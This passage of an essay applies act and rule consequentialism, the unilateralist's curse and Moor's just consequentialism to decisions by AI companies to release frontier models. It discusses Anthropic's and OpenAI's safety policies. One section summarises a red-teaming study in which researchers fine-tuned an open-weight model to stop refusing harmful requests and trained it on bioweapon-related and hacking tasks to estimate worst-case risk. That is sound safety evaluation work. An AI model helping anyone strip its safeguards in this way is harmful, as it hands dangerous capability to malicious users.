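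Glover's main reply to the weapons scientist appeals to side effects. If the scientist turns the job down, he can look for more useful research and campaign against weapons work without looking like a hypocrite. His refusal may also slightly lower the standing of such work among his colleagues. Glover admits that these effects don't always decide the matter, since an obscure scientist with a large family and no other job offers might do more good by accepting. He adds that a refusal by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could have a huge influence. A leading AI company is closer to Russell's position than to the obscure scientist's, so the side effects of its decisions are probably too large to ignore.

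Some people would refuse the job whatever the side effects. Glover quotes Solzhenitsyn, who was willing to let the lie come into the world and even dominate it, but not through him. A developer could say the same about a dangerous model. Glover objects that this keeps one's own hands clean while other people will probably suffer for it. A strict act consequentialist can't refuse on these grounds, because they look only at outcomes.

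### What a few months are worth

Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, as saying that leading American AI companies are often only a few months apart and that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones. These figures suggest that rivals can usually match a new capability quite soon, but not that they would release it in the same way. A rival that offers a hosted model with safeguards has not released the equivalent of published weights, which anyone can retrain.

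The rival's release may also be less certain than it looks. Suppose that a model would cause 20 more deaths a month than it prevents. If a rival is sure to release an equivalent model in four months, withholding saves 80 lives. But if there is a 10% chance that nobody else releases one for five years, the expected delay is

0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 60 = 9.6 months,

and withholding saves 192 lives. A small chance that the rival holds back more than doubles the value of restraint.

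A more basic problem is that the argument depends on the assumption that the rival's model would do the same harm as the developer's but not the same good. If the two models are comparable, the rival's will also do most of the good. In the example, the release still results in the loss of 80 lives, though the number would be larger without the rival. Replaceability alone makes the decision less important but doesn't change which option is better.

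The verdict changes only if the developer's release provides some benefit that the rival's would not. Revenue mostly benefits the company, so safety is a better candidate. Suppose the developer's model has stronger safeguards and causes only 10 more deaths a month than it prevents, and that half of the rival's users would choose it over the rival's. Releasing it now causes 40 net deaths over the four months before the rival arrives. After that, it lowers net deaths from 20 a month to 15, which offsets the early deaths in another eight months. This argument holds only if the safer model takes users from the rival without drawing in many new people.

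Even then, the developer could do better by keeping the model ready and releasing it on the day the rival's comes out. Doing so would save the same five lives a month without causing the first 40 deaths. The safety argument therefore supports releasing first only if users tend to stay with whichever model they try first, or if being first has some other advantage.

Months of delay can also be useful in themselves. In November 2026, Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei considers substantial in such a close race. Mathur reports that the company wanted time to better align the model with human values and protect its weights from theft, and that it had already fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Although Anthropic delayed training rather than a release, this suggests that even a company with close rivals can wait for a while.

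### Whether the release hastens the rival

A release can change the rival's schedule, which the argument treats as fixed. It shows competitors that a capability is feasible, and it may draw away customers whom they then want to win back. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a tension in Anthropic's strategy. Amodei thinks a leading company has more power to pull the others towards safer practices, but he writes that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

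Developers can easily underestimate the value of withholding a model because releasing it helps rivals build their own sooner. Suppose a rival would need 12 months to build a comparable model on its own, but only four after seeing a competitor succeed. Withholding would then delay the release of such a model by 12 months, but a developer that judges by how quickly rivals followed its past releases would estimate four.

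Glover calls self-reinforcing side effects of this kind spirals. For example, when people start selling a currency, others lose confidence in it and sell too. He notes that we often can't tell where a spiral will begin or how fast it will go, but a rational consequentialist takes the possibility into account. A developer would therefore include some chance that its release will set off a series of hurried releases by others, even if no one can estimate that chance precisely.

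### When every developer cites the others

Suppose three companies have equivalent models, and each would hold back if it expected the other two to do so. If each expects the others to release, they all release, and each can truthfully say that its own restraint would have changed nothing. If each expects restraint, none of them releases, even though the models, the risks and the companies' values are the same. So "they will do it anyway" can be true mainly because everyone believes it. Judging a policy by what would happen if every company adopted it avoids this circularity, but it ignores what rivals will actually do.

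It may also be unfair to leave restraint to others. Glover discusses an example from the philosopher David Lyons, in which eight men offer to push a car uphill when six would be enough. If one of them stands aside, the car still gets to the top, but the others have to push harder, and Glover accepts that this can be unfair. He doesn't think the same of someone who stays at home on election day, because that doesn't make voting harder for anyone else. A developer that releases while its rivals hold back is more like the man who won't push, since it takes their customers and makes their restraint more expensive. An act consequentialist can at least count that expense against releasing.

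### OpenAI's clause and the gpt-oss study

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the company's plan for handling risks of severe harm. Under the April 2025 version, if another developer has released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first confirm rigorously that the release has happened and conclude that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

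This clause is more cautious than the general argument, because it requires that the rival has already acted, not just that it is predicted to act soon. But a company that promises only to stay above its worst competitor has no fixed minimum standard. If several developers adopted the same clause, one careless release could allow all the others to lower their standards to just above that level. And "overall risk" already includes whatever the careless rival has added, which makes OpenAI's own addition look smaller.

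In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two models under the name gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers had first tried to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make the larger one. They trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests, then trained it further in biology and cybersecurity. The biology training used tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser. The cybersecurity training used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the attacker has to break into a computer system to find a hidden piece of text.

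The retrained model performed worse than o3, which OpenAI offered only through its own servers and had rated below its "High" level of capability in both fields. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance on what was already available. The researchers say these results contributed to the decision to publish.

The design is good because anyone who downloads the weights can attempt the same kind of retraining. The comparison with o3 also gives a reason for release that doesn't depend on rivals. If OpenAI has set its "High" level in the right place, a model below it is not dangerous enough to need the strictest safeguards. The comparison with other open models is a judgement of marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing systems and other developers' releases already create. On that basis alone, OpenAI could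 publish a far more dangerous model as soon as someone else had published one nearly as dangerous. The study also measured only what OpenAI's researchers could achieve in 2025. Better training methods may later produce more capable models from the same weights, which OpenAI can't withdraw.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, required stricter safeguards for more capable models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. But Anthropic could always revise the policy, and it had said that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments.

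Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 without the general pledge to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons in the announcement. Tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that it was high either. The American government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety rules. The company also might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. For example, it cited a report in which the research organisation RAND describes protection against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

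Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, adds a form of the replaceability argument. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued development without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for. The change therefore rests partly on a forecast, unlike OpenAI's clause.

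Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. It still promises to maintain its existing protections against the misuse of models for chemical and biological weapons. For "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its research staff or double the pace of AI progress, its promises to delay depend on competitors:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
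|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is no longer significant |
| Strong evidence that all competitors with such a model, or close to having one, can contain catastrophic risk | Delay as needed to meet or exceed their overall level of protection |
| Any other situation | No firm commitment to delay, but Anthropic "would strongly consider" a pause |

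Anthropic's two promises to delay follow the logic of replaceability quite closely. When no rival is near, withholding makes a large difference, and Anthropic promises to wait. If a single close rival is careless, neither promise applies. That may be when the world is in most danger, and also when Anthropic's restraint would achieve least on its own. In April 2026, version 3.1 added the sentence about considering a pause in other cases.

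The critics' main complaint is about trust. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders think Anthropic has broken its commitments, and that some now consider such promises by AI companies worthless. He asks why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't. In October 2026, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed the change among his criticisms of the company. Thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* says Amodei replied with his own list, which included costly decisions such as delaying its Mythos model and filtering biological content aggressively. Those decisions are reasonable evidence that the company will sometimes give up money for safety, but they don't show that a promise that depends on what competitors do has the same effect on them as one that doesn't.

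Anthropic's own announcement gives the critics some support on this point. It says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy, and it counts this as a success. If that policy influenced them, rivals' behaviour is not fixed, and dropping a pledge could influence them too. But copying a framework is much easier than pausing, so the example doesn't show that rivals would have joined a pause. Anthropic also has a fair point about feasibility, because a promise to meet a standard that no company can meet alone is in practice a promise to stop competing, and it is hard to believe that a company would keep it.

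In November 2026, Amodei held that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. But he also wants the industry to slow down, and Anthropic's six-week delay was a unilateral step in that direction. The argument that someone else will release a similar system anyway is weaker against a short delay than against an indefinite pause, because a company that waits six weeks may not lose its place.

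### How small additions become a large risk

Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as arguing that its own systems' risks are relatively lower in light of the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Other companies' releases may be unavoidable for Anthropic, but the industry as a whole could avoid them, and every other developer can call Anthropic's releases unavoidable too.

Suppose three developers release each new generation of models at about the same time, and each generation adds one percentage point to the yearly risk of a catastrophe, whether one developer releases it or all three do. If any one of them held back, the others would still provide the same capability, so each estimates that its own release adds 0.1 points.

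| Generation | Yearly risk before | Yearly risk after | Marginal risk according to each developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2% | 0.1 points |
| 2 | 2% | 3% | 0.1 points |
| 3 | 3% | 4% | 0.1 points |
| 4 | 4% | 5% | 0.1 points |
| 5 | 5% | 6% | 0.1 points |

The risk is now six times as high, but no developer ever made a decision that seemed to raise it by more than a tenth of a point. The baseline rises with each generation, so the next developer to decide starts from a more dangerous world and treats that as normal. The 15 estimates add up to 1.5 points, although the risk has risen by five. The other 3.5 points are missing because each developer subtracts the risk that the others would have created anyway.

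A moving baseline isn't necessarily a mistake. If companies release one after another, and each compares its model with the world as it is at that moment, the added risks sum to the total. If each release also brings benefits that outweigh its added risk, the whole series is worthwhile. The total is wrong when developers subtract releases that haven't happened yet, as in the table, or when they treat small risks as zero, as the bandits do with the beans. A company that ignores any increase below 0.2 points could approve 25 releases of 0.19 points each, which together add 4.75 points.

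Anthropic has some safeguards against this. When it relies on marginal risk, it has to explain how its models compare with competitors' and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution is small. These rules make growth in total risk easier to see but don't cap it.

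Such limits are rare in AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that developers tend to accept or reject each type of risk separately, and often have no explicit criteria for the total risk of a single model, let alone of the whole industry. In American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration, rather than the airlines or manufacturers, sets the maximum acceptable rate of catastrophic accidents. A similar limit for AI would stop the baseline from moving, but someone would still have to decide which developer must hold back once the industry reaches it.

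## Judging the rule that all developers would follow

A limit on the total risk from AI would be a rule for the whole industry, and a release that is harmless on its own could still break it. Rule consequentialism judges acts by the best general rules, so it can count such a release as wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) traces the idea to George Berkeley, who wrote in 1712 that the good of mankind should guide us when we frame moral rules, but not in ordinary moral actions.

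### Hooker's test

The philosopher Brad Hooker has developed a detailed version of the theory. His test compares whole codes of rules:

1. Suppose that the overwhelming majority of people everywhere, in each new generation, internalise a certain code. Hooker sets the figure at about 90%.
2. Estimate the expected well-being that would result, with some priority for the worst off.
3. Subtract the cost of getting people to internalise the code.
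4. Do the same for every rival code. An act is wrong if the best code forbids it. If several codes tie, the one closest to conventional morality decides.

Smith explains in *Measuring the Consequences of Rules* that people who have internalised a code are disposed to follow it, feel guilty when they break it, resent others who break it, and believe these attitudes are justified. They may still make mistakes or give in to temptation. Internalising a code can also do good apart from the obedience it produces, for example by reassuring people about how others will behave.

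Hooker and Fletcher (2008), in *Variable versus Fixed-Rate Rule-Utilitarianism*, defend a 90% acceptance rate as a compromise. It is close enough to 100% to keep the idea that moral rules are for everyone, but it leaves enough people who don't accept the code that the code needs rules for dealing with them. If everyone obeyed perfectly, rules about punishment would bring no benefit and still take effort to teach, so the best code would leave them out.

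The burden of teaching a moral code can affect which code is best. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a simple code is worth *n* once people accept it, and a more demanding one is worth *n* + 5. If the burden of teaching is 1 for the simple code and 7 for the demanding one, their net values are *n* − 1 and *n* − 2, so the simple code is better. Hooker counts only the burden of teaching new generations, who have no moral code yet. Otherwise the effort of persuading sexists to give up sexist rules would count against better rules.

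According to Hooker, the best code contains familiar rules against harming people, stealing, lying and breaking promises. It also requires people to prevent disaster, even if that means breaking another rule. Woollard (2022), in *Hooker's rule-consequentialism, disasters, demandingness, and arbitrary distinctions*, stresses that what counts as a disaster depends on the rule at stake. For example, saving one life justifies breaking a promise, but it doesn't justify cutting off someone's legs.

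Hooker designed this test for a moral code that everyone shares, so applying it to AI companies requires some changes. The people who accept the rule are now developers, though its effects on everyone still count. The effort of teaching the code becomes the effort of writing procedures, training staff and checking that they comply. With ten developers, 90% acceptance means that one of them rejects the rule. If Hooker's reason for ignoring existing sexist rules is sound, the difficulty of persuading today's companies to change their habits shouldn't count against a better rule either.

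### Three rules for releasing a model

Consider three rules that developers might adopt:

- **The net-benefit rule:** release a model when you expect its benefits to outweigh its harms.
- **The evaluation rule:** release a model only after independent evaluation.
- **The weights rule:** never publish the weights of a model above a stated level of capability.

The net-benefit rule uses act consequentialism as a decision procedure, which even act consequentialists rarely recommend. The rule is easy to write down, but no developer can predict what the others will do under it next month, and that gives all of them a reason to hurry.

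As it stands, the evaluation rule would let a developer commission a study, learn that its model helps people build weapons, and release the model anyway. The rule has to require that the evaluators also find the risk acceptable. Following it then takes time and money, and evaluators will sometimes block a model that would have done more good than harm.

The weights rule covers only one kind of release, the kind a developer can't reverse. It is simple, and a breach is usually easy to notice because the weights are public. Its main drawback is that people lose whatever they could have done with capable open models. Once several models above the stated level are freely available, the rule still forbids publishing another, even though doing so may add little risk. If testers underestimate a model, the rule permits a release it was meant to prevent.

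### Risk that adds up over releases

A rule applies to many decisions, so its total risk can be large even when the risk of each release seems tolerable. If a release has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, it has a 98% chance of passing without one. The chance that *n* releases all pass is 0.98ⁿ, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.98ⁿ.

| Number of releases | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
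|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% |
| 10 | 18.3% |
| 34 | 49.7% |
| 35 | 50.7% |
| 100 | 86.7% |

The Faust parameter is the highest risk of extinction that someone would accept for continued AI development. Häggström argues that if 2% is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably acceptable for GPT-6 and for each new model from other companies, and after "a few dozen releases" humanity is more likely to be extinct than alive. To keep the total risk of 35 releases below 2%, the risk from each release would have to stay below about 0.058%, or 1 in 1,700.

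The calculation assumes that each release carries a 2% risk, whatever happened before. That may be false. Suppose all developers use the same safety method, there is a 2% chance that it has a fatal flaw, and the first release would reveal the flaw by causing a catastrophe. If the first release causes no catastrophe, the later ones are safe too, so the total risk is 2%. Developers may also learn from each release. If every release halves the risk of the next, the total never reaches 4%. But if models become more dangerous faster than developers learn to control them, 50.7% is too low.

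As with marginal risk, a growing total need not trouble an act consequentialist if each release brings enough benefit of its own. The trouble starts when developers count the same benefit more than once. Suppose the future is worth 100 without some new kind of AI, 103 with it, and 0 after a catastrophe. One release with a 2% risk has an expected value of

0.98 × 103 = 100.9,

which is better than 100. If 35 developers all reason in this way and release at the same time, the expected value is

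0.493 × 103 = 50.8.

Each developer compared its own release with a world without the technology, although 34 others were about to provide the same thing. An act consequentialist who knew the others' plans would have decided against release. So the example doesn't refute act consequentialism as an account of what is right, but it shows why it might be a bad idea to give the net-benefit rule to 35 companies that keep their plans secret from one another.

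### The most optimistic developer decides

Even if no developer counts a benefit twice, some will misjudge their own models. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) argue in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that when each member of a group can take a step that affects everyone, the group will take it too often, even if all the members care only about the common good. A single member who overestimates the step's value is enough to make it happen.

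*The Unilateralist's Curse*, a 2013 working paper by Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, gives the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so and hadn't. Austin reportedly thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but they went on to destroy large areas of farmland. The publication of the hydrogen bomb's design is a closer parallel to publishing weights. Perhaps four governments knew the design and kept it secret, until the staff of a magazine, *The Progressive*, worked it out and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was more dangerous.

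The model behind the curse is simple. Let V* be the true value of a release. Each developer's estimate is V* plus a random error, and the developer releases if the estimate is above zero. If V* is negative, a developer wrongly judges the release to be good when its error is greater than −V*. The probability of this is

p = 1 − F(−V*),

where F(x) is the probability that the error is at most x. If *N* developers make independent errors, the chance that none of them makes this mistake is (1 − p)ᴺ, so the chance that at least one does is

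P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

With ten developers and a 10% chance of error for each,

P = 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 1 − 0.349 = 65.1%.

With five developers, the chance that at least one releases the system is 41%, and with 20 it is 88%. Overestimates and underestimates are equally likely in this model, so no individual developer is biased towards release. The bias comes from letting the highest estimate decide. If the release is good, the bias does no harm, because someone will probably recognise this and go ahead.

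The figure of 65% holds only if the developers' errors are independent. Developers run similar tests and read the same research, so they will often be wrong together. If their errors were perfectly correlated, the chance of a harmful release would be 10%, however many developers there were. If 10% is right for each developer, the true figure is probably between the two. But 10% may be too low. Everyone in the model acts for the common good, while a company that profits from a release is more likely to overestimate its value. The curse is milder for a release that the developer can withdraw, though harm may occur before anyone notices the mistake.

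The evaluation rule does fairly well in this model. If an evaluator wrongly approves 10% of harmful systems, and its errors are independent of the developer's, each developer has a 1% chance of releasing a harmful system. With ten developers, the chance of at least one such release falls from 65% to 9.6%. But if each developer may consult ten evaluators and use the most favourable report, that chance rises to 49%. A good version of the rule would therefore stop developers from choosing their evaluators, or at least make developers publish every report.

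### Lifting the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who act for the common good in such a situation should become less willing to act alone, until the group as a whole no longer acts too often. They describe several ways to achieve this.

Developers could start by sharing their data and reasoning, which may remove the disagreement. Sharing isn't always possible, because the information may be dangerous or commercially secret. People also sometimes still disagree after hearing all the arguments.

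A developer can also correct its own estimate without talking to anyone. The winner of an auction often pays too much, because the highest bidder is likely to have overestimated the value. Sensible bidders allow for this and bid less. Likewise, a developer that wants to release a system should estimate its value as if every other developer had considered the same question and was less optimistic. In one version of the mathematical model, where true values and errors both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, each of two developers should release only if its estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only if its estimate is above 1. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can often make such corrections in practice.

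The last option is to let the group decide while each developer keeps its own beliefs. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would lift the curse, because only one person's errors would then matter. A majority vote is better. If ten developers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly favouring a harmful release, the chance that six or more do so is about 1 in 6,800. When a vote isn't practical, a developer can try to imagine how the others would vote and act on the result.

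Majority voting differs from a veto, which lets any one developer block a release. If each of ten developers has an independent 10% chance of wrongly opposing a good release, a veto will block it about 65% of the time. This is the reverse of the unilateralist's curse. Deferring to national law may not help much either, since developers could release from whichever country has the most optimistic government.

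Deciding who should vote is hard. Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote among only those able to act leaves out people who thought the project was a bad idea and so never acquired the ability. In AI, such a vote would exclude anyone who decided against building advanced models because of the danger, and their absence seems likely to favour release. But perhaps a developer that intends to ignore the result shouldn't have a vote.

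The principle also seems to imply, awkwardly, that Galileo should have kept quiet about the Earth moving around the Sun and that Daniel Ellsberg should not have leaked the Pentagon Papers, since most people with access to them presumably opposed publication. Bostrom and colleagues admit that unilateral action may have done more good than harm historically. They suggest that either earlier scholars deferred too much to authority, and the curse helped to correct that bias, or humanity was lucky. They also suggest that a wider group of voters, including the public, might have supported Ellsberg. AI companies today show little sign of excessive deference, so the historical record is probably not a strong reason for them to reject the principle.

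A rule consequentialist could include such norms in the best code, which would make it wrong to break them, while an act consequentialist could use them only as guidelines for avoiding mistakes.

### Does the best rule collapse into "do what is best"?

A standard objection is that rule consequentialism turns into act consequentialism once we look for the best rules. Suppose the weights rule would prevent a release that does more good than harm. A rule with an exception for this case would have better consequences, so the best code should contain the exception. The same is true of every such case. After enough exceptions, the rule would require developers to publish whenever publishing is best, which act consequentialism already requires, so the rule would be redundant.

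The usual reply is that people who accept a rule with many exceptions don't apply the exceptions perfectly. They are tempted to believe that an exception covers their own case, and others can no longer rely on them to follow the rule. A long list of exceptions also takes more time and effort to teach. The best code therefore contains simple rules, even though following them sometimes has worse consequences than breaking them.

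The part about teaching is weaker for AI than for ordinary morality. A large company can hire lawyers to understand a rule for publishing weights that has 200 exceptions, whereas we could not realistically teach every child a rule against stealing with that many. The part about temptation is stronger, because the company's own staff would decide whether an exception applied to a product it wanted to release, and its rivals would expect them to find one.

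Podgorski's *Wouldn't it be Nice?* gives another reason why the two theories differ, which applies to the three companies that would each withhold only if they expected the others to. Whether they all release or all withhold, each is doing the best it can given what the others do, so act consequentialism permits both outcomes. The best rule for all three would lead only to all of them withholding.

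A rule consequentialist who escapes the collapse faces the charge of incoherence, because if good consequences are the point of having rules, it seems to make no sense to follow a rule when breaking it would have better consequences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theory contains no overriding aim to maximise the good. It consists only of the claims that consequences determine the best rules and that these rules determine what is wrong. People can follow it because they want to act in ways that they can justify impartially. This reply works better for someone who accepts rule consequentialism because it explains ordinary moral convictions than for someone who starts from the premise that only consequences matter. A developer who starts from that premise has reason to remain an act consequentialist and adopt strict rules as a precaution.

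### Rules that other developers ignore

A rule may also be excellent if everyone follows it and disastrous if some people don't. Podgorski discusses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of pacifism. If nobody ever used violence, the world would be peaceful. But in a world with murderers, people who follow the rule can't defend anyone. Also, if we judge rules only by what happens when everyone follows them, the rule "never use violence, unless someone else does first, and then kill as many people as you can" is just as good as pacifism, because its second half never applies.

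The weights rule has a similar problem. Suppose nine developers keep their most capable weights private, but a tenth publishes its own, and criminals use that model to attack hospitals. To defend themselves, the hospitals need a model they can run on their own, because they aren't allowed to send patient data to an outside company. Publishing a second model for defence might now do more good than harm, but the rule forbids it.

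Hooker's figure of 90% is meant to deal with such cases, because the best code must then take account of people who reject it. But the figure does not specify who those people are. If one developer in ten rejects a rule, the others can largely ignore it if it is years behind, but the rule may achieve almost nothing if that developer is the leader.

And in reality the share of developers that accept a rule may be much lower than 90%. A natural solution is a conditional rule, such as "hold back if the others do". Smith argues that this creates a serious problem, with an example about three factories on a river. The river stays healthy if at most one of them dumps its waste in it. Burning the waste is harmless but expensive. Each factory owner follows these rules:

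- If both of the others dump their waste, dump yours.
- If exactly one of them does, burn yours.
- If neither does, dump yours.

Every owner is following the rules if all three dump their waste, which pollutes the river, and also if two burn theirs and one dumps, which leaves the river healthy. So the consequences of everyone accepting these rules are indeterminate, and we can't say whether they are better than those of some other code. "Hold back if the others do" has the same defect, since developers comply with it both when all hold back and when none does.

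One way around this is a rule that depends on what others have already done, such as "don't release until another developer has released something comparable". If every developer starts by holding back and follows this rule, nobody releases first, so the outcome is clear. No company has to be the only one holding back, but the rule protects the public only while every company complies, because a single developer that releases anyway frees all the others to do the same.

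Hooker and Fletcher have a different answer for societies in which, say, only 60% of people accept good rules. Some rules, such as the one against killing innocent people, apply however many others ignore them. For the rest, they point out that the best code also requires people to do good for others and prevent disasters. These duties are limited by the total sacrifice that morality can demand of someone over a lifetime, not by the share that each person would have to contribute if everyone helped. Hooker does say that the theory must not demand sacrifices for the sake of people who could follow the same rule but won't. A developer could cite this as a reason not to hold back when its rivals don't. But restraint mainly protects the general public, who aren't breaking any rule about releasing AI.

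Podgorski thinks that rule consequentialists face a problem whatever percentage they choose, because they judge what a person should do by worlds that this person can't bring about. Suppose a donor has promised to pay for a cure for malaria if nine of the ten developers adopt a certain rule, but only two will ever adopt it, whatever anyone does. The cure is then irrelevant to what either of those two should do, yet it counts in the rule's favour under Hooker's test. The objection seems sound against using the test to guide one developer whose rivals reject the rule. It is less of a problem for people who want to know which rule the industry should work towards.

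### The 2026 calls for a coordinated pace

The letter "Pacing the Frontier", in July 2026, and an essay by Dario Amodei in September called for a coordinated pace of AI development. Such appeals are attempts to get more developers to accept a common rule, and they don't assume that developers already do. An act consequentialist can also count wider acceptance of the rule as a consequence.

How much they can achieve depends partly on which rule developers take from them. If each company concludes that it should slow down when the others do, Smith's problem arises, and all the companies may keep going at full speed without breaking the rule. Anthropic's current Responsible Scaling Policy already makes its firmest promises to delay depend on what competitors do. A rule to slow down modestly regardless of what others do is more robust, because a company can follow it alone.

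Anthropic's six-week delay was a step of this kind. On Hooker and Fletcher's view of sacrifice, it is defensible to accept such a delay and still oppose a full pause, as Amodei does. Six weeks is probably well within what morality can demand of a large company, even if no other company joins in, but stopping for good might not be. However, a delay by one company is far from general acceptance of a rule. If the risk comes from the industry as a whole, one company's six-week delay will reduce it only slightly, unless the company uses the time well or others follow its example.

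### When preventing disaster overrides the rule

Critics once accused rule consequentialists of worshipping rules, because they would apparently stick to a rule even if the result was catastrophic. Hooker's requirement to prevent disaster answers this objection, but with AI it may allow so many exceptions that the rules restrict developers very little. One developer could appeal to this requirement to publish forbidden weights because they might help stop a pandemic, and another to release an untested model because a careless rival would otherwise dominate the market.

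According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the requirement applies only when one option has very much more expected value than the other, so it doesn't turn the theory back into act consequentialism. It rarely applies in everyday life, because few promises or lies could lead to a disaster. But even a one-in-a-million change in the probability of human extinction would make a very large difference in expected value, and almost any decision about an advanced AI model could plausibly change that probability by that much in either direction.

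*How Much is Rule-Consequentialism Really Willing to Give Up* (2016) argues that the difficulty of teaching people to accept very demanding duties does not limit how much they must do to reduce existential risk. The article still considers this result acceptable, because removing persistent global harms also improves humanity's long-term chances of survival.

It is also unclear how much harm counts as a disaster. The philosopher Leonard Kahn imagines a demon who will torture eight million Londoners for a year unless John tells a lie. John should obviously lie, but if we remove Londoners one at a time, at what number would lying stop being justified? Woollard answers that saving one Londoner is normally enough to justify a lie. If John instead had to cut off someone's finger, the number of victims would matter, but there would probably be no exact threshold. A code that treated 500 victims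 as a disaster but not 499 would be hard to learn, because the distinction would seem arbitrary. Woollard regards this vagueness as a strength of Hooker's theory.

Vagueness is more dangerous for a company. A written policy with a somewhat arbitrary number can be better than letting executives decide what counts as a disaster when they are about to launch a product. The unilateralist's curse applies here too. If any of ten developers can break the weights rule by declaring an emergency, and each has an independent 10% chance of doing so wrongly, the chance of at least one mistaken publication is again 65%. Letting an independent body declare the emergency would be safer, although that body might act too slowly in a real one.

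The requirement also applies to the decision to withhold. Hooker normally limits how much morality can demand of anyone, but he makes an exception when extreme sacrifice is the only way to do something like save a large part of humanity. If the evidence showed that a release carried a serious risk of extinction, a developer might have to give up the product even if that ruined the company. When a developer can describe a possible disaster from releasing and another from withholding, and has no good evidence about which is more likely, neither option has very much greater expected value than the other, so the ordinary rule still applies.

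## Moor's just consequentialism

Rule consequentialism judges rules only by their consequences, whereas Moor (1999), in *Just consequentialism and computing*, puts a test of justice first. He wanted to bring together consequentialist theories and deontological ones, which start from rights and duties, although philosophers usually present the two as rivals.

The paper is five pages long and is about computing in general. No one seems to have published an application of it to the release of advanced AI, so anyone who wants to apply it that way has to work from Moor's own words.

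### Policies and policy vacuums

Moor uses "policy" for any rule of conduct, from a law to an informal guideline. "Don't steal computer chips" is a policy, and so is turning off your computer when you have finished, though the second has little ethical significance. He regards every action as an instance of some policy, because people may, must or must not act that way in that kind of situation. On this view, a developer that publishes a model's weights is acting on a policy even if it has never written one down.

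Moor thinks people reflect more carefully when they see an act as an instance of a general kind. Policies also help other people plan. If a restaurant has a policy of recording callers' phone numbers, customers who object can block caller ID or eat somewhere else. A policy is stricter than a suggestion, but it can have justified exceptions.

New uses of computers often create what Moor calls policy vacuums, situations for which there is no policy or only an inadequate one. *Reason, Relativity, and Responsibility in Computer Ethics* gives as one example the question of whether a supervisor may read an employee's email. This is hard to answer without first deciding whether email at work is more like a letter in the company's files or a private phone call. Published weights are similarly hard to classify. Anyone can study and build on them, as with a scientific article, but they are also like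 a working machine because they are useful to people who have no idea how they work. Rules for publishing articles may therefore be a poor guide to releasing weights. Moor expects people to keep revising their concepts and policies as the technology changes and they discover new consequences.

### What a just policy protects

To compare policies, one needs to know what counts as a benefit or a harm. Moor names life, happiness and autonomy as the core goods. He defines happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain, and autonomy as six goods that people need whatever their goals are: ability, security, knowledge, freedom, opportunity and resources. The initials of the six spell "ask for".

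People rank these goods differently. Some would give up happiness for knowledge, and some would rather die than live without freedom. But Moor thinks all rational people value these goods highly, both for themselves and for those they care about, since otherwise they would not survive for long. He takes this as evidence that people from different cultures can evaluate policies by common standards.

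A single AI model can add to some of these goods and reduce others. A model that helps doctors may save lives and spread knowledge, but a fraudster can use it to deprive people of security and resources. Withholding it also denies people some of these goods, because access to a useful system gives them abilities and opportunities.

Wanting these goods for oneself doesn't make a person ethical. Moor requires people to avoid inflicting unjustified harm on others, and he treats the core goods as marking fundamental human rights, at least in the negative sense that others must not take them away. Anyone who uses computers to harm people has to justify the harm. Häggström's demand that developers show their systems to be safe therefore fits Moor's theory better than the expected-value formula.

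A complete ban on harm would be too strict, though. Moor accepts that punishment and self-defence can be right, so he needs a way to tell justified harm from unjustified harm. He takes it from Bernard Gert, his colleague at Dartmouth College.

### The impartiality test

The test has two steps:

1. Describe the policy by its morally relevant features, without regard to who in particular gains or loses.
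2. Suppose that everyone knows about the policy and may follow it. Could a rational, impartial person accept this?

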